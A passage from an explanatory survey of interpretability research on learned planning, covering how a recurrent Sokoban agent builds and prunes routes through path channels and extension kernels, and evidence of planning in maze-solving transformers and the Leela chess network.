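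Extra thinking time doesn't always help the network. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its output layers so that it could play on larger boards, then tested it on long zigzag levels. It solved all of them up to 15×15 and none that were 16×16 or larger, however much time it had. Exact value iteration could have solved the larger levels with more sweeps. The new output layers were less accurate than the originals, which may have contributed to the failures. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the thinking time a level required did not track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve it.

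### Pacing before acting

The agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these loops on medium-difficulty levels, most of them starting within the first five steps. Every step reduces the agent's reward, so the loops are wasteful unless the extra computation improves its later moves enough to make up for the loss.

Several results suggest that the agent uses cycles as extra time to think. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent think for six steps before moving, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They also replaced individual cycles with the same number of thinking steps, and in at least 60% of levels the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported that 82% of cycles disappeared when the agent had a matching amount of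 time to think.

Taufeeque and colleagues then trained new agents that could also choose to do nothing, with a penalty between half and all of the penalty for a move. The lower the penalty for waiting, the more the agents waited. The total number of steps spent waiting or walking in loops stayed roughly the same, so waiting had replaced much of the walking in loops. This is good evidence that training favours the delay itself.

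The network might stall without representing that it is stalling. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle scored only 31%, compared with 13% for always predicting a cycle. If the agent's preferred move keeps changing until its plan settles, it might simply walk in circles in the meantime, and training might preserve this habit because it is useful.

### Decoding the plan square by square

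Bush and colleagues wanted evidence from inside the network. They required a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. They did not require an explicit model of the world, which a model-free agent lacks by definition.

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store its plan as a map of the board, and defined two concepts for each square. *Agent approach direction* is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either concept can also take the value "never". In the corridor with a box at B and a target at D, the agent will enter B and C from the left and push the box right off both, so these two squares get directions and the others get "never". The labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers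 assigned them after each episode.

The smallest probes have 160 parameters and take as input only one layer's 32 activations at one square. Larger probes take the activations from a three-by-three patch. Baseline probes of each size received the visible contents of the same squares instead of the activations. The table gives F1 scores for the second layer. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Each figure is the average over the five possible labels, so a probe can't score well by answering "never" for every square.

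| Probe | Agent direction, from activations | Agent direction, from observation | Box direction, from activations | Box direction, from observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One square | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Three by three | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The baselines show that these probes can't compute the plan from nearby walls and boxes alone, so the network must have computed most of it. The larger patch also adds little when the probe reads activations, so the information about a square is mostly in the activations at that square.

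Bush and colleagues also tested the rival hypothesis that the agent stores an ordered list of its upcoming actions. Probes for these actions did only a little better than their baselines, even though they took an entire layer as input. The agent seems to store where moves will happen, but it is unclear whether it stores when. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that a map of box directions is not quite a full plan, since it leaves out the order in which to push the boxes and the agent's route between them.

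Taufeeque and colleagues' probes read all three layers at once, on harder levels. Their box-direction probe scored 0.86 overall and correctly predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. At the start of a cycle, it scored 0.51, compared with 0.68 at similar times outside cycles, but its score then rose faster during the cycle. The agent therefore paces when its plan is poor, and its plan improves during the pacing.

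### Plans that grow and change

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows, they saw routes growing over successive ticks. Some grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, often several at once, until they met. The researchers describe this as a parallel form of *bidirectional search*, which searches from the start and the goal at the same time.

The arrows also changed in ways that looked like evaluation. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box through a short corridor, which would have trapped another box behind it, then switched to a longer route. In other levels, it planned to push two boxes to the same target, then sent one elsewhere. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the decoded plans became steadily better predictions of what the agent would do over five thinking steps (15 ticks).

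The averages are good evidence that plans improve with computation. The evidence that the network evaluates plans is weaker because it comes mostly from selected examples on handcrafted levels. The network might drop a bad route because it predicted the consequences, or because a learned rule weakens arrows near certain patterns of walls and boxes.

Taufeeque and colleagues define search more strictly, requiring a system to generate several full or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the best. They found that the agent replaces one plan with another, but saw no sign that it holds several plans at once and compares them by value. They concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search in this sense. The two teams largely agree about what the agent does, but differ over whether revising a plan counts as search, which also affects whether the agent is a mesa-optimizer.

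The plans do not depend on recurrence. Both teams decoded similar plans from a feed-forward network trained on Sokoban, where the plan improved with each layer through the early and middle of the network. In such a network, each planning step has its own weights.

### Changing the plan

Both teams also intervened on the activations to test whether the agent uses these plans. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long way to succeed, where the agent normally took the short one. The two ways were paths for the agent itself in 200 levels and routes for a box in another 200.

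A trained probe has 32 weights for each label, which form a direction in activation space. Bush and colleagues added the weights for "never" to the activations at the squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the activations at the first square of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random weights of similar size.

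| Layer changed | Agent takes long path | With random weights | Box takes long route | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random controls succeeded fairly often, and their results varied widely between sets of weights. Disturbing the short route is apparently sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. Still, the trained weights did better at every layer. Bush and colleagues had marked only the first square of the long route, but after successful interventions the decoded plan usually showed the whole route, so the network had apparently filled in the rest.

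In another test, the interventions improved the agent's play. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels similar to those with the sealed corridor, and the agent solved none of them without time to think. It solved many of them immediately when the entrance square was marked as one it would step onto, or when the nearby box was marked as one it would push out of the way. Marking the square worked well at the second layer, and marking the box worked well at the third. The improvement is harder to explain as mere disruption, because the agent had to carry out a correct solution that it would otherwise have missed.

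Taufeeque and colleagues used interventions to try to change the direction at a single square in standard hard levels. With the box-direction probe, they succeeded 49.3% of the time on average, and 82.5% of the time if any one of the three alternative directions counted as a success. With the agent-direction probe, the figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%. Bush and colleagues succeeded over 90% of the time, probably largely because both routes in their handcrafted levels led to a solution, whereas an arbitrary change in a hard level often makes it unsolvable. The agent tended to resist changes that would get a box stuck, and it usually returned to a better plan once the intervention stopped.

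Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of their agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. Copies with more accurate plan representations generally solved more additional levels when given time to think. This fits the view that the plans produce the benefit, but many abilities improve together early in training, so the interventions are better evidence.

### Directions without values

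These experiments establish that the agent builds a plan over several ticks and uses it to act, but not what rule each tick uses to change the plan. If value iteration ran separately for each target, with a value for each square a box could occupy, arrows pointing towards higher values would appear first near the target and then further away, so the plan would seem to grow backwards. If the network then traced the route from the box, the plan would seem to grow forwards. A flood fill that recorded the direction it came from could produce the same arrows, and so could a rule that extends each arrow by one square.

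To tell these apart, a researcher would want to know whether each square holds a number that depends on its distance from a target. Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict value, but only the network's single estimate for the current board. Probes that read a whole layer explained 98% to almost 100% of the variation in this estimate, and probes that read one square explained 41% to 79%. They suspect that the whole-layer probes mostly count how many squares the agent still has to walk over. They found no sign in the single-square probes of separate values for different plans. This is weak evidence against a map of values, because the probes were trained to predict the same number at every square.

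The agent's mistakes are stronger evidence against exact value iteration. When Bush and colleagues removed a wall partway through a level to open a shorter route, the agent changed its plan in three of the five examples they show and kept the longer route in the other two. If the agent had still been running value iteration, the values along the opening would have risen and the plan would have changed every time. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level in which the agent endlessly swaps two boxes on and off the same target, losing reward on every step. Approximate value iteration could make such mistakes, but so could a learned rule that stores no values.

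Single-square probes and edits can't show which rule the network uses, because the rule is in the weights that connect one square's activations to the next square's. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines those weights in the same network that the 2024 study probed.

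## The Sokoban agent: evidence from its weights

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* recovers much of the rule the Sokoban agent uses to extend its routes. The paper first appeared as *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). Its result is the closest case so far to detecting value iteration from weights in an agent that nobody designed to plan. The agent's algorithm shares several parts with value iteration, but it is a different method because it grows routes from both ends and tends to keep whichever connects first.

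### Path channels

The network has three layers with 32 channels each. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 by hand and sorted them by what their activations seemed to track:

| Group | What the activations track | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | The direction in which a box will leave a square | 20 |
| Agent movement | The direction in which the agent will leave a square | 10 |
| Combined path | Several of these directions mixed together | 29 |
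| Next action | The move the agent is about to make | 8 |
| Entities | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Unlabelled | Unclear | 21 |

The first three groups are the *path channels*, 59 in all. In the corridor from A to E, suppose the agent at A is going to push a box from B to a target at D. A box-right channel is then active at B and C and inactive everywhere else. The channels represent a longer route as a chain of such squares, each pointing to the next, and the chain can switch to another direction's channel at a corner. The earlier probes were in effect adding these channels together.

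Two boxes sometimes have to cross the same square in different directions. To represent both moves, the network uses separate channels for moves within about 10 steps and moves 10 to 50 steps away. Suppose one box will soon cross a square moving right, and another will later cross it moving down. The short-term right channel suppresses the short-term down channel at that square, while a long-term down channel holds the later move. After the first push, the suppression ends and the later move passes into the short-term channel. The map of directions therefore stores some of the order of the moves, which the probes had not been able to show.

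The channels couldn't be labeled by inspection alone, because many are displaced, with the activity for one square appearing a square or two away, and some represent a planned move with a negative number. Training doesn't penalize either, because the next kernel can undo both. To find the displacements, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel from 17 features, five describing the current board and twelve describing future moves. They repeated this for every shift of up to two squares in each direction and kept the best fit. The predictions for box-movement channels correlated with the real activations at 0.66 on average, against 0.21 when the features described only the current board. These channels clearly track future moves, though a correlation of 0.66 leaves much of their activity unexplained. Some of the rest is probably planning that the features can't express, such as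 routes that the network evaluated and discarded.

### How a route starts and grows

The picture of the board passes through two convolutional layers with no nonlinearity between them, and then through another kernel into the memory. Because these steps are linear, Taufeeque and colleagues could multiply them together into single kernels nine squares wide. The merged kernels can be read directly against the coloured squares of the picture, unlike the separate layers, where the first could mix its channels in any way that the second undoes.

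Each merged kernel responds to an object a few squares away in a particular direction. For the box-right channels, a box activates squares to its right and a target activates squares to its left. Before the recurrent layers process the route, these activations already form a short segment leading away from each box and another leading into each target.

*Linear plan extension kernels* lengthen the stubs by one square at a time. Once the displacements and signs are corrected, the kernels for a box-right channel have roughly this form along a corridor, where *w* is a learned positive weight:

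| Kernel | Weights on the channel (left, same, right) |
|---|---|
| Forward extension, from a box | *w*, 0, 0 |
| Backward extension, from a target | 0, 0, *w* |
| Value iteration, step right | 0, 0, 0.9 |

The backward kernel is the same as the shift kernel of value iteration, but with a different weight. Both kernels update a square using the number at the square that the move leads to. The forward kernel has no counterpart in value iteration, because value iteration doesn't propagate anything outward from the starting position.

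*Turn plan extension kernels* copy activity from one direction's channel into another's, so that a route going down can bend to the right. They have smaller weights than the linear kernels, so routes tend to run straight until something blocks them. This bias suits Sokoban because pushing a box in a new direction takes at least two extra steps, as the agent first has to walk around the box.

On their own, these kernels would carry a route through walls and past targets, just as the corridor's two kernels carried a reward through a wall at C. The network prevents this with negative contributions at the squares where a route should stop. Some come directly from the picture and others from the entity channels. Value iteration networks and Earle and colleagues' hand-written flood handle walls in much the same way.

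Taufeeque and colleagues call the extension kernels a transition model because they encode which square a push leads to. That description seems fair for one box on open floor. But the network treats each box separately, so the kernels contain no general rule for how one box's move changes what the others can do.

### Choosing between two equal routes

In one level, a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. By the second tick, the stubs from the picture have made both routes visible, and the down and right channels are about equally active at the box's square. The network settles on down at that square at the sixth tick, while the extension kernels continue to lengthen both routes until the eighth.

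The choice depends on the kernels that link the short-term box channels to one another. At any square, each channel strengthens itself and weakens the other directions. The total then passes through a *sigmoid*, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is a *winner-takes-all* mechanism. A toy version with invented weights shows how it works, where *d* and *r* are the activations for down and right, and σ is the sigmoid:

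$$d \leftarrow \sigma(11d - 10r), \qquad r \leftarrow \sigma(10r - 10d)$$

| Pass | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.002 |

The directions differ only in their self-weights, which are 11 for down and 10 for right. This difference is enough to break an exact tie. In the trained network, the self-weight is also larger for down than for right. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, the competition stopped and both routes stayed active.

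The real memory update is more complicated than the toy, but less so than the LSTM equations suggest. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced parts of the update with their average values to see what the network could do without. Averaging the gate that controls forgetting reduced the solve rate by only 2.7%, and averaging the stored cell state at the start of each step reduced it by 21.3%. Averaging any of the other gates left the network unable to solve a single level. For most purposes, then, a channel's activation *h* at a square is roughly

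$$h \approx o \cdot \tanh(\mu + i \cdot j)$$

Here μ is a constant, *i* and *o* are gates that can be positive or negative, and *j* is a sigmoid gate between 0 and 1. Each gate applies kernels to neighbouring activations, sums the results, and squashes the sum into a fixed range. If a competing direction pushes *j* close to 0, the contribution of *i* almost disappears. The short-term right channel uses *j* to suppress a later move down.

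The kernels also show how the network turns a plan into a move. They copy a box-down route into an agent-down channel, shifted up by one square, because the agent has to stand above a box to push it down. The agent channels then use their own extension kernels to find a path to the box. Four of the next-action channels pick out the move at the agent's current square. The network takes the maximum of each over the whole board, which activates one of four other channels at every square, and the output layers read the move from those.

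### Backing out of a dead end

Taufeeque and colleagues traced what happens when a route fails on a 20×20 level. The route grows backwards from the target, so it records pushes in the opposite direction to its growth. At a junction, it can continue upward, recording pushes down, or turn left, recording pushes to the right. The linear kernels are stronger than the turning ones, so the route continues upward. It hits a wall, turns left into a box-right channel, and hits a second wall.

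At the second wall the box-right channel becomes strongly negative. The extension kernels multiply negative activations just as they do positive ones, so the negative activation spreads back along the route towards the junction. There it weakens the downward pushes until the alternative, a push to the right, takes over. The route then grows to the right and meets the one coming from the box.

The forward and backward kernels both extend and prune routes. The forward kernels prune routes that grew backwards from a target, and the backward kernels prune routes that grew forwards from a box, so the network needs no separate mechanism for undoing a plan.

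To test the explanation, Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activations near the second wall to be positive. The pruning stopped, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They then searched 512 levels for similar moments, in which a planned square lost more than half its activation in one step just after a neighbouring square's activation had turned negative. Making the negative activation positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% in the short-term ones.

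The short-term figure is weak. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that negative activations in those channels also take part in the winner-takes-all competition and in avoiding positions where a box gets stuck, and that they did not filter these cases out. This may well explain the weak figure, but until someone filters them out, pruning by negative activation is well supported for distant moves and only partly supported for imminent ones.

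### Testing the account

If the path channels hold the plan, the agent should play badly when those channels have no memory. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations in one group of channels with those the network would compute from the previous picture alone, starting with a blank memory. The channels could still respond to the board but could not build on earlier steps.

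| Channels without long-term memory | Number of channels | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The fair comparison is between the two groups of 37 channels, and the path channels matter about four times as much. The other channels still matter somewhat, so the path channels don't hold everything the agent carries from one step to the next.

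In another test, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels according to their labels at 10,000 moments from ordinary play. They counted a success if the agent then took any of the alternative actions they were aiming for.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box-direction probe (2024) | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent-direction probe (2024) | 20.7% |
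| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |

The channels barely improve on the probe for boxes, where the margins of error overlap, but they are far better for the agent's own path. Their success rate for the agent's path is still only 53.2%, partly because the agent channels control the move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. Edits to the next-action channels succeeded about 99% of the time, but this is less impressive because the output layers read the move almost directly from those channels.

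A more demanding test of an explanation of the weights is whether researchers can use it to predict how to improve them. The agent had failed on zigzag levels of 16×16 and above, however long it had to think. Labelling the path channels showed that it failed because activations faded as a route grew longer, until there was no activation left to extend. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, so its kernels had never needed to extend longer routes. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the kernels that update the memory by a constant.

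A factor of 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25×25 and a 40×40 version of the level with the dead end. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40×40 level entered a loop and could not back out, while activations elsewhere changed chaotically. Multiplying all the network's weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well.

The repair is good evidence that the account of the kernels is right, since it was based on that account and helped on levels where the network had always failed. It also shows a limit of reading weights: the kernels are the same on every board, but the algorithm they implement fails on large ones, and the kernels' shape alone doesn't show at what size. Finding that size requires working out how quickly the activations fade.

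### Compared with value iteration

Some parts of the mechanism match value iteration well, and others don't match at all:

| | Value iteration | The Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Where updates come from | Neighbouring states | Neighbouring squares |
| Direction of spread | Backwards from rewards | Backwards from targets and forwards from boxes |
| Knowledge of moves | Where each action leads | Where each push takes a single box |
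| Choice between actions | A maximum that treats all actions alike | Competition with unequal weights |
| The losing action | Keeps its value | Loses its activation |
| Effect of distance | A fixed discount for every move | No fixed ratio, but long routes fade |
| Step penalty | Included in every value | Missing from the path activations |
| Dead ends | Low values | Negative activation that prunes the route |

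The agent's algorithm resembles value iteration in its local updates, its backward spread and, to some extent, its competition. But almost any route-finder built from convolutions would probably share these features, so the differences are better evidence of which algorithm the agent uses.

Take the maximum. With one value for each action, the backup for pushing a box down from square *s* is

$$Q_{\text{down}}(s) = r + \gamma \max_a Q_a(\text{square below } s)$$

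where *r* is the immediate reward and the maximum runs over every direction in which the box could go next. The network's down channel also receives activity from the square below. But it adds up the contributions instead of taking the largest, and it gives more weight to another push down than to a turn. The competition between directions comes separately, at the square itself, and it changes the losers. In value iteration a second-best action keeps an accurate value and can become the best one later. Here it fades towards nothing.

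The network's handling of route length resembles value iteration even less. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two routes for bringing a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. They started the network with both routes in its memory, except for the last two squares of each. Both routes reached the target, but the longer one arrived with higher activation through the linear kernels, and the network chose it and pruned the shorter one. When they left out three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter, the network chose the shorter one.

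Value iteration would take the shorter route both times. With a discount of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for the last push, the first push is worth 0.9⁶ (about 0.53) on a 7-push route and 0.9¹² (about 0.28) on a 13-push route. Starting from a half-finished drawing would not change the result, because value iteration converges to the same values wherever it starts.

The network selects the route that reaches the target first, and activation strength breaks ties. In ordinary play this usually favours the shorter route, because routes grow one square per convolution. The agent therefore appears to prefer short routes, although its path channels don't store route length. Only a test that separates length from arrival time can reveal the difference. This test used a single level with an artificial starting state, so it would be weak evidence by itself, but its result is also what we would expect from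 the kernels.

The first route to arrive also wins in a flood, as it did at B in the corridor with two unequal exits. The Sokoban network revises its plans mainly when a route runs into an obstacle. A better route that arrives late has to overcome suppression from the route that is already winning. That may be why Bush and colleagues' agent, which has the same architecture, sometimes kept to a longer route after they opened a shorter one.

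The signal weakens somewhat with each square along a route. This fading seems to be a side effect of weights that were strong enough for 10×10 boards, not a discount. It did not lead the network to choose a 7-square route over a 13-square one, and reducing it let the agent solve larger levels.

Value iteration never removes anything, so it has no equivalent of pruning. Pruning more closely resembles DT-Net's dead-end filling, in which a wave also travels back from the point of failure. The resemblance is loose, because dead-end filling works on every passage in the maze, while the Sokoban network prunes only routes it had started to plan.

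### What became of the value function

The first version's subtitle was *finding a transition model and value function in an RNN that plays Sokoban*. The case for a value function was that the activations in path channels both record a plan and determine, by their size, which route survives the competition, and that the extension kernels pass positive and negative evidence along a route. The abstract called the activations "analogous" to a value function, but the discussion referred to the network's "learned value function".

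Taufeeque and colleagues themselves supplied the main evidence against the stronger wording. The training reward included a penalty of 0.1 for every step, which a value function in the usual sense has to take into account, but they found that the path activations do not capture the length of a plan at all. The path activations are better described as scores for choosing between competing directions.

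Taufeeque and colleagues had renamed the paper by December 2025. Their abstract, published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, doesn't mention a value function. It describes the kernels as part of a learned transition model and the algorithm as "planning-like". The conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, partly keep the older claim. They list "sort of a value function" among the things the researchers can identify, and still present the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer.

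The network also outputs an estimate of total future reward, which Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably computes by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the plan's length affects this estimate, but only after the competition has determined which plan to follow. Someone who found the estimate with a probe could easily mistake it for evidence that the network chooses its routes by value.

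### How much came from the weights alone

Taufeeque and colleagues watched the channels on many boards, decided what each one stood for, and only then interpreted the kernels between them. This order matters for anyone who wants a weight-level signature, because the kernels alone were not enough to identify the algorithm. By the architecture's equations, the three layers contain 24,576 three-by-three kernels that link one memory channel to another. Without channel labels, a kernel with one large weight above its centre could be either a plan extension kernel or a correction between two channels displaced by different amounts.

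Reading the kernels still explained why routes grow in both directions and what happens when one hits a wall, which watching the activations could not. Bush and colleagues had suspected bidirectional search from pictures of decoded plans, and the forward and backward kernels showed the mechanism behind it.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tried several standard ways to avoid the manual work, including pruning the network, automated circuit discovery, and *sparse autoencoders*, which are separate networks trained to split activations into simpler features. None worked well. In He and colleagues' very sparse graph network, by contrast, even ranking connections by the size of their weights was enough to find the circuit.

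AI systems may take over some of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of six AI research agents a trained box-pushing agent and asked them whether it formed plans. The group had no access to the web or to the findings of Bush and colleagues, whose study Chung co-wrote. Du and Chung divided those findings into 11 parts, and the group rediscovered an average of 75.8% of them over three runs. A simpler multi-agent system with the same experiment time rediscovered 6.1%.

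The agents were good at finding probes for future moves but weaker at using them in interventions. They did not discover that the network plans from both ends, the finding on the list that the kernels later confirmed most directly. Discovering this required building on the probes to study how the plans grew. All 11 findings concerned behaviour and activations, so the experiment doesn't test whether AI agents could have read the kernels.

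Taufeeque and colleagues describe their account as partial. The 21 unlabelled channels sometimes matter, apparently more on difficult levels, and they think these channels act as heuristics that strengthen or weaken particular routes. Routes also tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of in every direction, but only when the box and target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other, and the researchers have not found out why. They reverse-engineered only one network. They were fairly confident that any DRC(3,3) trained on Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning would give the same results, but said they couldn't prove it. The results on large boards also depend on a replacement for the output layers that gives the same next move as the original 77.9% of the time.

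## Transformers: mazes, chess, graph search and language models

In the Sokoban network, a kernel's layout shows which neighbour a square reads from. Transformers, the architecture behind language models and the strongest chess-playing network, have no such layout. Researchers have found signs of planning in several transformers, mostly in their activations. The closest match between a transformer's trained weights and a Bellman-style update comes from a tiny transformer trained to estimate values.

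### Attention replaces the fixed neighbourhood

A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, such as words or the squares of a maze, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Information moves between tokens through *attention heads*. For each token, a head uses trained matrices to compute a query *q*, a key *k* and a message *m*. It then updates token *i* with a weighted average of every token's message:

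$$h_i = \sum_j \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_l e^{q_i \cdot k_l}}\, m_j$$

The fraction is the share of attention that token *i* gives to token *j*. The matrices are the same for every input, but the shares are activations, so the network recomputes which squares count as neighbours for each input. Someone reading the weights has to show that the queries and keys select the right squares on every possible map.

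The maximum is hard to spot too. In the corridor, suppose a head at B attends only to A and C, which have values of 0.729 and 0.9, and scores each by its value times a constant *c*:

| *c* | Share of attention on C | Result at B, before discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.815 |
| 10 | 85% | 0.874 |
| 50 | 99.98% | 0.900 |

The head averages its neighbours when *c* is 0, as diffusion does, and takes almost exactly their maximum when *c* is 50, as value iteration does. The two algorithms differ only in the size of one product of trained matrices.

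### Recursive transformers on large mazes

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a transformer that runs repeatedly on its own output. It keeps two states, each with 512 numbers per square. In each round, a low-level module updates one state twice, and then a high-level module updates the other once. Each module has four layers, so two rounds make a *segment* of 24 layers. HRM runs up to 16 segments. Its answer is checked after every segment during training, so like DT-Net it learns to improve whatever partial answer it has.

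In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified this design into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which uses one two-layer network for both jobs. Both models trained on 1,000 mazes of 30×30 squares, plus rotated and reflected copies. The shortest route in each maze is more than 110 moves long. HRM solved 74.5% of new mazes with 27 million parameters, and TRM solved 85.3% with 7 million. A network of HRM's size that answered in a single pass solved none.

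A version of TRM without attention also solved none, although it beat the standard version on Sudoku by 87.4% to 74.7%. In that version, fixed weights connect every position in the grid to every other. Jolicoeur-Martineau suggests that this gives the network too much capacity on a large grid. These behavioural results show that repetition and attention help, but not what the repeated step computes.

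### A route that appears too early

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) tracked HRM's answers from one segment to the next. It counted a route as valid if it joined the start to the goal without crossing walls or branching, which is easier than matching the listed answer exactly. Routes were valid in 24.7% of mazes at first and 88.7% one segment later, and the figure then levelled off near 93%.

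This is too fast for value iteration with one sweep per layer. Two segments contain 48 layers, so a front moving one square per layer would get 48 squares from the goal. Two fronts, one from each end, would cover 96 squares, still short of 110. HRM must either move information further in each layer or use a method whose running time doesn't depend on the length of the route. Dead-end filling is one such method, since the number of passes it needs depends only on the depth of the deepest side passage.

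Rodrigues and Kang also intervened on the two states. When they replaced the low-level state with one from a different maze, the share of valid routes fell by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fifth segment onward. The same swap in the high-level state had little effect until the last segment, where the share fell by 26 points. The low-level state therefore seems to hold the route during the computation, and the high-level state matters most for the final output. On Sudoku the high-level state holds the solution throughout, so the network's design doesn't determine which role each state takes.

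Probes on HRM's activations predicted whether a square was on the best route with 98.8% accuracy, but they did not identify the mechanism. Deleting the directions they found did no more damage than deleting random ones. In Sokoban, by contrast, edits along the probes' directions redirected the agent. Breaking HRM's activations into sparser features did not identify the mechanism either. Removing the 50 most active features lowered the maze score by 2.99 points, while removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.35.

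If HRM ran value iteration, it would assign each square a number that depended on its distance from the goal. Rodrigues and Kang trained a probe for that distance, which is the most direct test for value iteration, but they marked the result as unreliable because the target hardly varied in their evaluation data. They describe HRM as refining a solution step by step while respecting the puzzle's constraints, a description that fits value iteration, dead-end filling and many other methods.

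### False fixed points and local influence

With a discount below 1, value iteration has only one fixed point and converges to it from any starting values. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) found that HRM, by contrast, sometimes gets stuck in a state that gives a wrong answer, even though a correct stable state also exists.

Most of Ren and Liu's evidence comes from Sudoku. On a typical hard puzzle, the error stays level for many segments and then suddenly drops to zero, or it never drops. They therefore call the process guessing. Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly because the sudden drops come at different times. This may explain why Rodrigues and Kang, who relied largely on averages, describe the same model as refining its answer gradually.

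In mazes, false fixed points were rarer. HRM nearly always found the route in the first few segments or not at all, and it failed mostly because its state kept changing. Ren and Liu combined the answers of ten copies saved at different stages of training, which raised accuracy from 74.5% to 92.1%. The copies must have failed on different mazes, which would be odd if they had all learned the same exact algorithm. Adding a second attempt with start and goal swapped brought accuracy to 93.3%.

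Ren and Liu noticed that one false fixed point in Sudoku was a shallow local minimum in the number of broken rules, as if HRM were minimizing that number. They warn that it would be premature to say HRM runs an optimization algorithm.

In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) measured how far influence spreads. They added noise to the activations at one square of a route and recorded what share of the resulting change fell within one step of it. In TRM's high-level updates the share was 0.580, compared with 0.026 expected by chance. When the disturbance carried over to a later cycle, the share fell to 0.039. Individual updates therefore look local, and repetition spreads their effects.

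Value iteration and flooding both require local updates, so this result doesn't distinguish between them. The 0.580 figure may also overstate how much neighbours influence one another. "Within one step" includes the disturbed square itself, so some of the 0.580 could come from that square keeping its own noise.

A newer recurrent model, described in *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026), traces routes more visibly. It solved 61.6% of 39×39 mazes, and its attention moved along a path through the maze as it worked. This looks more like following a route than updating every square, but the evidence comes from observing activations without intervening on them. None of the studies of these recurrent maze solvers identifies the algorithm or reads one from the weights.

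### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess gives clearer evidence because each puzzle has a known best line. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with an explicit tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied only the network, which picks a move in a single pass through 15 layers. The network has 109 million parameters and uses one token for each of the 64 squares. It learned by imitating the results of tree searches.

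"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000, that the chess network Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of these, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

To test this, they made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the altered board into the run on the original board, one square and layer at a time. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations at the third move's destination reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the ordinary squares averaged 0.55.

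One attention head often carried information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. When Jenner and colleagues set that single connection to zero, the log odds fell by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A simple probe also predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

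Other heads resemble a model of how pieces move. Of 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues found 22 that attend along knight moves, 27 along bishop moves and 29 along rook moves. They then took the heads that match the piece making the third move and blocked them from reading that move's destination, which would hide its consequences. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles.

A Bellman backup also passes information from later states to earlier ones. But a full backup in chess would assume the opponent's best reply to each of the player's moves, then take the best of those moves. Jenner and colleagues found no comparable effect at the opponent's destination square, and suggest the reply may be obvious in these puzzles. They studied only one line of play, did not test whether Leela compares several, and did not recover the exact algorithm. Their evidence comes from activations and interventions,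 and they inferred the heads' roles from attention patterns on particular boards.

### Longer lines and competing moves

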